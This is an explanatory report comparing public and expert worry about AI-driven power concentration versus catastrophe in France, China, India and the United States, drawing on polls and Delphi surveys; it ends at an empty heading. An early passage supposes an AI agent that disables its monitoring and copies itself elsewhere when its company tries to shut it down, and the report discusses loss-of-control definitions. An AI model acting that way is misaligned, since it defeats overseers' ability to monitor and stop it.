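# Why countries worry about different AI risks: concentrated power and catastrophe in France, China, India and the United States

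## What counts as worry about power, and what as worry about catastrophe?

Worries about artificial intelligence (AI) fall broadly into two kinds. Some people worry mainly about who will hold power through AI, whether a few large companies, their own government or a foreign one. Others worry mainly about catastrophe, including human extinction. Most countries have some of both, in different proportions. France, China, India and the United States are useful to compare because they differ widely in their politics, past dealings with foreign technology and distance from the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Explaining why the proportions differ requires definitions precise enough to count each kind of worry, but the definitions in use overlap.

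Power concerns are worries that AI will concentrate wealth, control or surveillance in companies, states or foreign powers. For example, police can use facial recognition software to match faces from street cameras against a database. People can object to this even when the software works exactly as its makers promised, because officers can now learn who went to a demonstration or a clinic, while the people on camera have no comparable way of watching the officers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) use the term "power centralization" more generally for AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own powerful systems or have access to them.

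*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how power could become concentrated. A company with more data builds better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. A state gains from cheaper surveillance and from handing administrative decisions to software, which removes officials who might have used discretion. When the gain goes to a foreign power, the worry is often discussed as one of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run and govern its own data, computing and AI without depending on foreign firms or states.

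Catastrophe concerns are worries that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) free access to its cloud servers, notice it doing something harmful and try to shut it down, but find that the agent has disabled the monitoring and copied itself elsewhere. Specialists call this loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain that control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it would require capabilities that could undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The Singapore definition also includes a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many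 decisions that they can no longer go back to making them themselves.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take scenarios in which people lose control of AI. A review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds only "weak plausibility" for them, but treats even that as a reason to keep monitoring. Worry about catastrophe also covers cases where the AI obeys its users, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with an AI's help.

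Studies use "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as an event that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and leaves room for recovery. They define an existential risk as one that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Saeri and colleagues set the bar for catastrophe at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The two thresholds for catastrophe differ by a factor of hundreds in the number of people harmed, so comparing percentages for "catastrophe" from different studies means little without checking how each defines it.

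Some fears are about both power and catastrophe. For example, a government could use AI to watch every citizen, predict unrest, and run the police and army with so few people that no mutiny or general strike could bring it down. This would be an extreme concentration of power, and it might be permanent. Grey and Segerie therefore list a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks, even if it kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues likewise put "authoritarian lock-in" at the catastrophic end of their scale, and concede that it might belong nearer to a hundred million deaths than to one million.

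A survey will count someone who fears that dictatorship as worried about power or about catastrophe, depending on the answers it offers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a classification of risks drawn from earlier frameworks, places power centralisation under socioeconomic and environmental harm, and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) under AI system safety. It also notes that some risks span several domains. It makes sense to count the lasting dictatorship as a worry about both power and catastrophe. Many familiar worries, such as biased hiring software or chatbots that make things up, are about neither. Losing a job to AI counts as a worry about power only when the complaint is that the AI's owners keep the gains.

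### Likely, bad, or on one's mind

"Worry" about a risk can refer to its likelihood, its severity or its salience, which is how readily it comes to mind. Someone may think extinction by AI very unlikely, regard it as the worst thing that could happen, and go months without thinking about it. The same person may be certain that the police use facial recognition, consider it a moderate wrong, and remember it at every camera on the way to work. This person worries more about extinction if worry means severity, but more about facial recognition if it means likelihood or salience.

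Risk managers assess likelihood and severity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to estimate both for each risk they identify, and loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess. The code reasonably leaves out salience, or how much attention a risk gets, since a system does not become more dangerous because people talk about it. But salience matters a great deal when comparing national debates. Saeri and colleagues measured it separately. Experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity for risks in their own field, then answered a separate question about which three of all 24 risks concerned them most.

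Framing makes parts of an issue salient. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines salience as making a piece of information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. He describes framing as selecting some aspects of an issue to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. His example is American news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause and recommended support for the other side.

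The same facts about the runaway agent can raise either worry, depending on how a journalist presents them. An article might describe a company that nobody holds to account and offer liability law as the remedy, which feeds worry about power. If it instead describes a machine that nobody understands and offers a halt to development as the remedy, it feeds worry about catastrophe.

Framing can greatly change what people choose. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 72% of subjects chose a disease programme described as saving 200 of 600 people, but only 22% chose the same programme when it was described in terms of the 400 who would die.

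### Why the format of a question matters

In an invented example, pollsters interview 1,000 people in one country. They first ask "What worries you most about AI?", an open question that people answer in their own words. Surveillance comes up in 300 answers and extinction in 30. Later they ask "Is there any risk that AI could cause human extinction?", a closed question with fixed answers, and 600 people say yes.

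A newspaper could truthfully report either that 60% of the country sees a risk of extinction or that ten times as many people bring up surveillance as extinction. The 600 people who said yes to the closed question agreed only that extinction is possible, and some of them may put the chance at one in a million. The 30 who named extinction unprompted showed that it is uppermost in their minds, but not how likely they think it is. Suppose that in a second invented country 600 people again say yes to the closed question, but 150 name extinction unprompted and 150 name surveillance. The two countries would have the same result on the closed question, but their debates would sound very different.

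Real polls on other subjects show gaps of this kind. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll, taken after the 2008 American presidential election, about which issue had mattered most to people's vote. The economy was chosen by 58% of those who saw it on a list of five options, but named by 35% of those who had no list. Answers that were not among the five came from 8% of those who saw the list and 43% of those who didn't.

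Ferrario and Stantcheva (2022), in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, give the likely reasons: a list can prime people to pick something they would not have thought of, and it can leave out what they do care about. Pew usually asks open questions about national problems near the start of an interview, because people otherwise repeat ideas from earlier questions. Asking about extinction first would bias the answers to any later open question about what people fear.

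Open questions are not necessarily more reliable than closed ones. People skip them more often, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains, so silence is weak evidence of indifference. Researchers also have to sort the answers, and Ferrario and Stantcheva warn that simple word counts understate a topic that people express in many different words and overstate one that has a buzzword. Extinction more or less has a buzzword, while people describe concentrated power as Big Tech, Big Brother, monopoly, spying or "the Americans". A careless count will therefore probably understate worry about power, perhaps by different amounts in French, Chinese, Hindi and English. Open answers can also help by showing how people understood a question, a use that Singer and Couper (2017) recommend in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses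 to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*. For example, a respondent who fears "losing control" may mean an unstoppable machine or the software that sets her shifts.

### What polls, expert surveys and texts can show

Polls are the only direct evidence of what a population thinks, provided that the sample resembles the population, which it often may not. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined a database of AI surveys and found that, of 112 studies, only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Another 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. In India, that method is likely to reach young, urban and English-speaking people first. The paper also found that 88% of the questions in public opinion studies were about what people know or believe about AI and 4% were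 about their emotions, so these studies contain little evidence of how worried people feel.

Comparing countries adds further problems. Pew Research Center notes that less educated respondents tend to agree more readily with any statement an interviewer reads out, which matters when the countries differ in schooling. People also answer less candidly on sensitive subjects, and questions about excessive state surveillance are more sensitive in some countries than in others.

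Expert surveys show what specialists believe, and the better ones show why. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. This procedure removes disagreements that come only from misread definitions. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as summaries of expert opinion, not as real-world frequencies. An international panel also reveals little about any single country unless it includes enough specialists from there, recruited in the same way as the rest. The results depend a good deal on who counts as an expert, because machine-learning engineers and human-rights lawyers may both know AI well and fear different things about it.

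Newspapers, speeches, laws and national strategies are evidence of what editors and officials chose to stress and what they left out. In Entman's example, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War was full of argument over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, but hardly anyone raised negotiation. A researcher who only counted opinions for and against would have found a lively debate but missed that omission. Entman also cautions that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to influence readers.

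A claim that a country "worries about" surveillance could be about its public, experts, media or government, and these groups may disagree. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the Korea AI Safety Institute's remit includes loss of control, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These official mandates don't show that Koreans fear runaway AI more than Americans do.

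### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the expertise explanation, countries differ because their people or specialists know more or less about AI. This is somewhat plausible, since studies of other new technologies, and of particular uses of AI, have found that knowledge can shape attitudes, although Dreksler and colleagues note that the link does not appear for every attitude. Understanding AI might lead people to fear extinction or to stop fearing it. Either way, national differences should shrink among equally well-informed people, and computer scientists in Paris, Beijing, Bangalore and San Francisco should have views closer to one another's than to their neighbours'. If French and American specialists differ in the same way as French and American newspapers, that would be evidence against the explanation.

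According to the exposure explanation, people worry more about catastrophe the closer they are to frontier AI, its developers and its incidents. This explanation gives the most definite forecast for the four countries. Grey and Segerie name the United States and China as examples of the few states whose companies could train the largest models in 2025, so worry about catastrophe should be highest there and lower in France and India. Within each country, people who work near the leading companies should be more alarmed than other people, and alarm should rise after serious incidents.

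The emphasis explanation is that people with similar knowledge stress different risks because of history, institutions, media and funding. Entman's remark that culture might be defined as the stock of frames common to a social group is close to this idea. If the explanation is right, the four countries could give similar answers to closed questions about how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be, and still differ in what people name unprompted, what newspapers cover and what laws address. We would expect French debate to focus more on surveillance, sovereignty and market power, Indian debate to focus more on access, dependence and exclusion, and Chinese debate to reflect the government's own priorities. We would expect American debate to include worries about both power and catastrophe, with organised advocates for each. We would also expect these differences to persist among experts,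 and this prediction most clearly distinguishes the emphasis explanation from the expertise explanation.

Emphasis is also the easiest of the three explanations to misuse, because a country's past nearly always contains something that fits a conclusion already reached. An explanation based on emphasis needs a traceable route from the past to the present concern, such as a scandal that produced a law or a funder that paid for a field of research. The United States is a poor test of these explanations because closeness to the developers, technical knowledge and money for research on catastrophe all occur together there. China is a better test because its companies are near the frontier but its institutions are very different. A low level of concern about catastrophe there would be strong evidence against exposure.

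## What do ordinary people in the four countries fear?

In a September 2026 poll, French and American adults gave almost the same answers when asked whether AI might destroy humanity. The British firm Public First ran the poll online for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September in France, the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain. In France, 62.3% of 2,094 adults saw at least a moderate risk, according to the technology site Clubic. In the United States, the figure was 63%, according to POLITICO, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

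The French and American publics differ a little more in how alarmed they are. Among the French, 12.2% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 23.5% called the risk significant and 26.6% called it moderate. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) puts the American shares for the same answers at 17%, 20% and 26%, from a sample of 2,064. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap between 12% and 17% in samples of this size, so Americans are probably more inclined to think destruction almost certain. But the top two answers together come to about 36% in France and 37% in the United States. Across the six countries, an average of 12% chose "almost certain", according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), so France is at the average and the United States is above it.

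One person could use "moderate" to mean a risk of one in a hundred and another to mean one in three. The firmest finding may be that few people dismiss the risk entirely, since only 6.3% of the French ruled out any danger.

The poll also took place when AI risk was prominent in the news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, had resigned in protest at AI development that he considered out of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the AI race to slow down, and on 14 September President Trump dismissed the risk of extinction as a hoax. This news may have made respondents more likely to call the risk significant.

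A year earlier, only a minority seemed to worry about extinction by AI. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes an August 2025 survey in nine Western countries, including France and the United States. Respondents picked the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% in each country picked robots or AI, while 53–65% picked nuclear war.

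This is consistent with POLITICO's poll. A person can see a moderate risk from AI and still think nuclear war and two other dangers are more likely to wipe out humanity. Fear may also have grown over the year. Because the two pollsters asked different questions, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from events.

### Support for a pause

Public First also asked whether AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the significant benefits it could bring. In France, 48.3% chose a pause and 33.4% chose to continue. In the United States, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. A pause was the most popular answer in every country surveyed, with support ranging from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, though without a clear majority in any.

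The pause option combines two opinions, that AI is already good enough and that the risks justify stopping. An illustrator who fears losing clients to image generators could choose it without worrying about extinction. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people fear catastrophe than the answers to the question about destroying humanity.

Support for a pause varied less by party in France than in the United States. In France, 55.8% of people planning to vote for the left-wing New Popular Front wanted a pause, as did 50.6% of those backing the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% of those backing the far-right National Rally. In the United States, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted one, compared with 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump. Even so, about 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

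French opinion split more evenly on competition between countries. If it meant safer and more responsible AI, 42.6% would accept France falling behind, while 40.2% would rather take risks to stay in the race, a tie given the 2.2-point margin of error. In Britain and Canada, about 53% accepted falling behind. Among French men, 50.3% wanted to keep up, compared with 31% of French women. Respondents weren't asked for their reasons, but some who wanted to keep up may fear depending on American or Chinese companies, which would be a concern about concentrated power, and others may simply want the economic growth.

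Public First asked whether AI company employees who warn of extinction really believe it or are advertising how powerful their products are. Adults in all six countries surveyed leaned towards thinking them sincere, Digi24 reports, although Trump's voters were more suspicious than Harris's. In France, 49.2% thought them sincere and 25.4% suspected marketing, with suspicion highest, at 34.2%, among people aged 25 to 34.

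Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, sees these results as a classic technology panic. He points out that at least a third of adults in every country except Spain rarely or never use AI, and he expects fear to fade with experience. If he is right, heavy users should already be calmer, but the French results don't clearly show this. Only 4.8% of French people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 22% of all French adults. Yet this age group is also the keenest on a pause in AI development, with 55.3% wanting one.

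American data partly support him. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that in a Gallup poll from the same month, 68% of Americans who use AI daily were worried about it, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried it. Daily users were the least worried, but occasional users worried more than people with no experience. Using AI may reduce worry, or calm people may take it up more readily. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist behind the poll, says the data can't settle which.

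### Why Gallup finds hope and Pew finds concern

As of 2026, one large poll suggests that people around the world feel good about AI, and another suggests that they are worried. For the first, Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) concludes from the results that optimism outweighs concern. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

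Pew Research Center's surveys give a gloomier impression. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country. When Pew repeated the question in 37 countries in 2026, the medians were 37% more concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited.

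Most of the difference comes from how the two organisations ask the question. Pew makes people weigh their feelings against each other and give a single answer. Gallup asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so one person can be both happy and worried. A woman in Lille might enjoy using a chatbot to write letters but worry much more that her daughter won't find office work. Gallup would count her as both positive and negative, while Pew would record her as more concerned than excited.

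Gallup's averages of 72% and 41% add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents reported both kinds of feeling. The real share is probably higher, since some people will have reported neither.

Gallup chose this format after trying a question closer to Pew's. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025, in which interviewers asked whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried". Many participants wouldn't choose. One Indian participant called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a British participant was calm about their own situation but worried about jobs for people starting their careers. Gallup dropped the either-or question because it left out too much of what people were saying.

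That is a fair reason, but the replacement biases the result in a different way. Gallup counts curiosity as a positive feeling, though people are often curious about things that frighten them. It also asks these questions only of people who have heard of AI, a median of 81% across the countries, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Gallup defines AI through uses such as writing text and making images, and names familiar tools as examples, so respondents will probably think of a chatbot rather than a police camera or a company's hiring software. Pew's phrase "increased use in daily life" covers police cameras more easily.

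Results from Ipsos, another polling company, fall between the two. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness were nearly equal across 32 countries, and often the same people felt both. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the Stanford University institute's yearly review of AI, reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while anxiety also rose. Mixed feelings seem to be normal, and a poll that forces a choice will record whichever feeling is slightly stronger.

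Americans are gloomy about AI in polls by Gallup, Pew and YouGov, so the wording of the questions can't explain their gloom. Gallup found that negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Roughly half of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in the survey. In YouGov's poll, 38–39% of Britons and Americans had an unfavourable view of AI and 25% had a favourable one.

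French adults generally seem less negative about AI than Americans, though not very positive. YouGov found that 31–36% of people in the four English-speaking countries expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in the five Western European countries, including France. Pew found no overall rise in concern in France between 2025 and 2026, although concern did grow among people aged 50 and over. Diego-Rosell, discussing Gallup's survey, described worry about AI as a Western phenomenon, but he told Gault that he had not yet seen results from France or Germany, two of the largest Western countries.

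### Jobs come before power or catastrophe

Losing work is the most widespread specific fear in these polls. In 34 of the 37 countries in Pew's 2026 survey, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. In the United States, around seven in ten or more expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up seven points in two years. French women were ten points more likely than French men to expect job losses, and in both France and India, adults under 35 were more likely to expect them than those aged 50 and over.

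People seem to be thinking of the country's jobs more than their own. In YouGov's nine countries, 45–66% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, yet 67–80% of people in work were not worried about the effect on their current job. The two answers are consistent, because most jobs can survive in an economy that is losing many. But together they suggest that even where many people expect job losses, most may not feel personally threatened.

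Pew's question about inequality comes closer to measuring concern about power, because it is about who gains from AI. About four in ten Americans said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, and liberals were 31 percentage points more likely than conservatives to say so. Few people in any country thought AI would reduce inequality, and in 29 of the 37 countries fewer than one in ten did.

Many more people in the United States expect AI to cause job losses than expect it to increase inequality. They may think the losses will fall on rich and poor alike, or they may have thought less about who gains. Uncertainty is common on both subjects. In some middle-income countries, around four in ten adults or more don't know how AI will affect jobs, and in many of these countries people with lower incomes and less schooling are especially likely to be unsure. A low percentage for any worry in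 such a country can therefore mean that people have no opinion yet.

In June 2026, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France, India and the United States. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) reports that the most common fears were losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described AI that "takes control", though they may not all have meant the same thing by "control". The survey took place before the September headlines, so those headlines didn't prompt these answers.

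Just over a third of respondents in that poll placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This is a better sign than POLITICO's question of how much AI worries people, because respondents had to weigh it against other subjects. It doesn't show which of AI's risks they had in mind.

### What the polls show for China and India

Chinese respondents are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. In a Gallup survey of people who had heard of AI, 93% of those in China said it would mostly help people in their country and make their own daily lives better, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026).

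Sources disagree about the United States. Cave reports that 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica reports that 36% gave a negative answer. Cave's version fits better with Gallup's other results, in which the United States ranks as the most concerned of the Western countries, but the exact figure remains doubtful. In both versions, the share of Americans with a positive view is well below 93%.

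China's 93% may overstate people's optimism, because they may be guarded about a technology that their government promotes. Optimism about daily life is also weak evidence of how people view rare disasters. A commuter can expect trains to improve her life and still think a serious crash possible. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, makes a similar point about Asian governments. Many of them present AI mainly as a means of economic growth, but she says this doesn't necessarily mean they are unconcerned about catastrophe.

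One poll covers all four countries, but its published figures are only for young people. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets from July and August 2025. Respondents rated how serious several possible global problems were, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Among Gen Z, people born from about the late 1990s onwards, 40% in India and 40% in the United States chose "very serious", compared with 18% in France and 13% in China.

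General concern in China is probably low, since this poll and Gallup's both found it low using different questions. Fear of speaking openly can't fully explain the result, because the figures were also low among young people in Italy (13%) and Japan (12%), who have much less reason to guard their answers.

But young people's views are a poor guide to everyone else's. Roughly half of Italian adults told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, even though GlobeScan's figure for Italy is as low as China's. In Greece, Pew found that 59% of older adults were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of younger ones. If age groups in France or China differ by a similar amount, the Gen Z figures may be far from the national ones.

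Indian opinion is the hardest of the four to interpret. In Public First's poll, India was among the countries most confident that AI would improve society, behind only Nigeria and Vietnam. Yet in GlobeScan's poll, young Indians called the dangers of AI very serious as often as young Americans did. Both polls may be right, since people can expect great benefits and still take the dangers seriously. One Indian interviewed by Gallup thought AI might improve in future but could for now "even ruin lives". Young Indians may well be thinking of economic dangers, given how many of them expect AI to eliminate jobs.

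The high Indian figure could also come partly from how people use the scale. GlobeScan asked about AI in a list of global problems, and some people call almost every problem on such a list very serious. This habit may be more common in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, which are all near the top of GlobeScan's ranking. Comparing AI with the other problems in each country would help check this.

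Sampling matters more in India than in the other three countries. GlobeScan calls its survey representative, but it was online, which favours urban and educated people in India and, to a lesser extent, in China. Ipsos (2026) also interviewed about 1,000 Indians online, for Google, in the autumn of 2025. For its 2025 survey, Pew drew nationally representative samples and interviewed Indians face to face and the French by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). When an online poll and Pew's disagree about India, Pew's is the more reliable guide to what Indians as a whole think. GlobeScan's 40% is better read as the view of young, connected Indians, who are probably also the most exposed to arguments about AI.

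### Do the publics divide over power and catastrophe?

The table shows the figures that can be compared across at least two of the four countries. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Question and date | France | China | India | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 | 62.3% | – | – | 63% | Clubic; Common Dreams |
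| AI development should pause, September 2026 | 48.3% | – | – | 48% | Clubic; The Blaze |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, August 2025 | within 9–16% | – | – | within 9–16% | YouGov |
| Dangers of AI "very serious", Gen Z only, July–August 2025 | 18% | 13% | 40% | 40% | GlobeScan |
| AI will mostly help people in the country, 2026 | – | 93% | – | 36% (reports conflict) | Crónica; Cave |
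| Whether AI will make society better or worse, June 2026 | among the most negative | – | among the most positive | most negative, with Canada | Zhang and Johnson |

On this evidence, the French and American publics hold similar views on whether AI could destroy humanity and whether its development should be paused, so fear of catastrophe is not particularly American. They differ more on AI in general, which Americans view more negatively. GlobeScan's large gap between young French people and young Americans might seem to point the other way, but it dates from a year earlier and concerns unspecified dangers. The respondents' youth is unlikely to explain the gap, because the youngest French adults were the most in favour of a pause in September 2026.

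The French could still care more about power. To find out, a pollster would need to offer the same people surveillance, corporate power and extinction as answers, or let them name their own worries, and then publish the results by country. None of the results above comes from such a question, though YouGov's come closest. In all nine countries, more people thought AI was damaging national democracy than helping it, while few put AI among the most likely causes of extinction. Damage to democracy could mean concentrated power or fake videos at election time.

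Polls that compare worries about AI suggest that people usually fear extinction less than nearer harms. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the leading concerns were misinformation, job losses and data privacy, with less concern about threats to civilisation. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from late September, found the same order among Americans. While 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Extinction's low rank doesn't mean that people fear concentrated power most, because misinformation and job losses are mostly not worries about power, and data privacy is only partly one.

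Neither POLITICO nor YouGov asked people in China or India its question about extinction, so the premise remains untested there. General optimism about AI is only weak evidence of how they would answer. Few young Chinese see serious dangers in AI at all, so it would be surprising if the Chinese public were as alarmed about extinction as the French and Americans. It is hard to make even that guess about India.

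Gallup plans to publish survey results from 140 countries in early 2027, which may fill the gap for France. The survey measures awareness and use of AI, feelings about it, its expected impact and trust in the accuracy of its answers. The results will give a better idea of how many people in each country are worried, but not whether they fear AI itself or its owners.

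## What do AI experts fear, and does knowledge explain the differences?

If differences in knowledge about AI explain why countries worry about different risks, experts should have similar worries across borders. Surveys of experts could test this, but their headline results conflict. In one survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. In another, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Most of the conflict comes from how the questions were worded, as it did in polls of the general public.

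### Concentrated power is near the top of the list

Few surveys have asked experts to weigh AI's risks against one another. Saeri and colleagues did so in a Delphi study, asking 272 experts from 37 countries three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The panel therefore consisted mostly of people who study AI's risks, and only about 4% worked for a frontier AI company.

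The experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation second, at 23.5%. Both shares are about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale came third, at 22.1%, followed by loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems, at 21.6% each.

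No risk came close to a majority, partly because the list splits both concentrated power and catastrophe across categories. State surveillance shares a category with disinformation, and loss of control could fall under dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The 23.5% figure therefore probably underestimates how many experts count some form of concentrated power among their main concerns.

The study's probabilities come from fewer people. Only the 80 experts who claimed expertise in power centralisation, for example, rated how severe it could be. Each published probability is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts put on catastrophic harm. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for power centralisation. With its margin of error, the estimate for power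 centralisation ranges from about 12% to 25%, so the order of the three is uncertain. Experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic harm was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

"Catastrophic" could also mean different things for different risks. The top level of the scale includes a "total surveillance state" as well as mass deaths, so an expert rating weapons probably pictured deaths, while one rating concentrated power may have pictured permanent authoritarian rule. The 18% is good evidence that specialists in concentrated power think it could be disastrous, but not that they expect it to kill a million people.

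The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. For reckless competition between developers it fell from about 17% to 7%, but for power centralisation it fell only from 18% to 11%. Different starting points don't explain why power centralisation fell less than competition. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start higher have more room to fall, and power centralisation started higher. One panellist offered a better reason. The companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, so technical fixes do little to prevent power from centralising.

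The study can't show whether these fears differ by country, because it reports the whole panel's answers together. Of the 211 experts with a recorded region, 79% came from North America or Europe and only 17 people came from Asia. The raw data are public, so someone could try to compare the regions. But if the Asian experts claimed expertise in power centralisation as often as everyone else did, only about five of them rated that risk.

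Those 17 may not have been typical of their countries either. Many of the study's co-authors sat on the panel, and three of the co-authors are from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

### How half and 3% can both be right

A team at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server. Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% wrote about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

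One member of the team, Karanam, read and sorted the answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she calls the results a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. She adds that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

In the same results, only 3.9% of the researchers named the concentration of power, so a newspaper could just as fairly have reported that AI researchers don't worry about the dominance of large companies.

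Including related categories raises the totals for both worries but leaves them about even. Adding alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total for catastrophe to about 10%. Adding profit-driven development (3.2%) and criticism of tech companies (2.1%) brings the total for power to about 9%. Both totals are rough, because one answer could count towards as many as three categories. They also leave out "misuse", and Karanam notes that few people who mentioned it explained what they meant.

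The figure of one half comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Half of them estimated at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

One researcher with consistent views could easily contribute to both headlines. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is nearly certain that fake videos will disrupt elections in the next few years. AI Impacts would count her among the half who see a serious risk of extinction. The London team would count her under misinformation, and her answer would not show that she had ever thought about extinction.

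Both questions have weaknesses. AI Impacts asked for a number without letting respondents say that another risk mattered more to them. "Disempowerment" also covers more than extinction, and some people may have taken it to include a permanent dictatorship. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen.

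Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. That seems right, and the London survey couldn't have done it. Because it asked about only "one thing", the 3% leaves out researchers who are very worried about extinction but consider misinformation slightly more pressing.

Worry about power also appears less common in answers to open questions than in answers to closed ones. Only 3.9% of the London team's respondents named the concentration of power unprompted, but a majority agreed, when asked, that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. An advocate on either side can therefore make the other side's concern look marginal by quoting answers to open questions about that concern and answers to closed questions about their own.

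### A European panel on power and democracy

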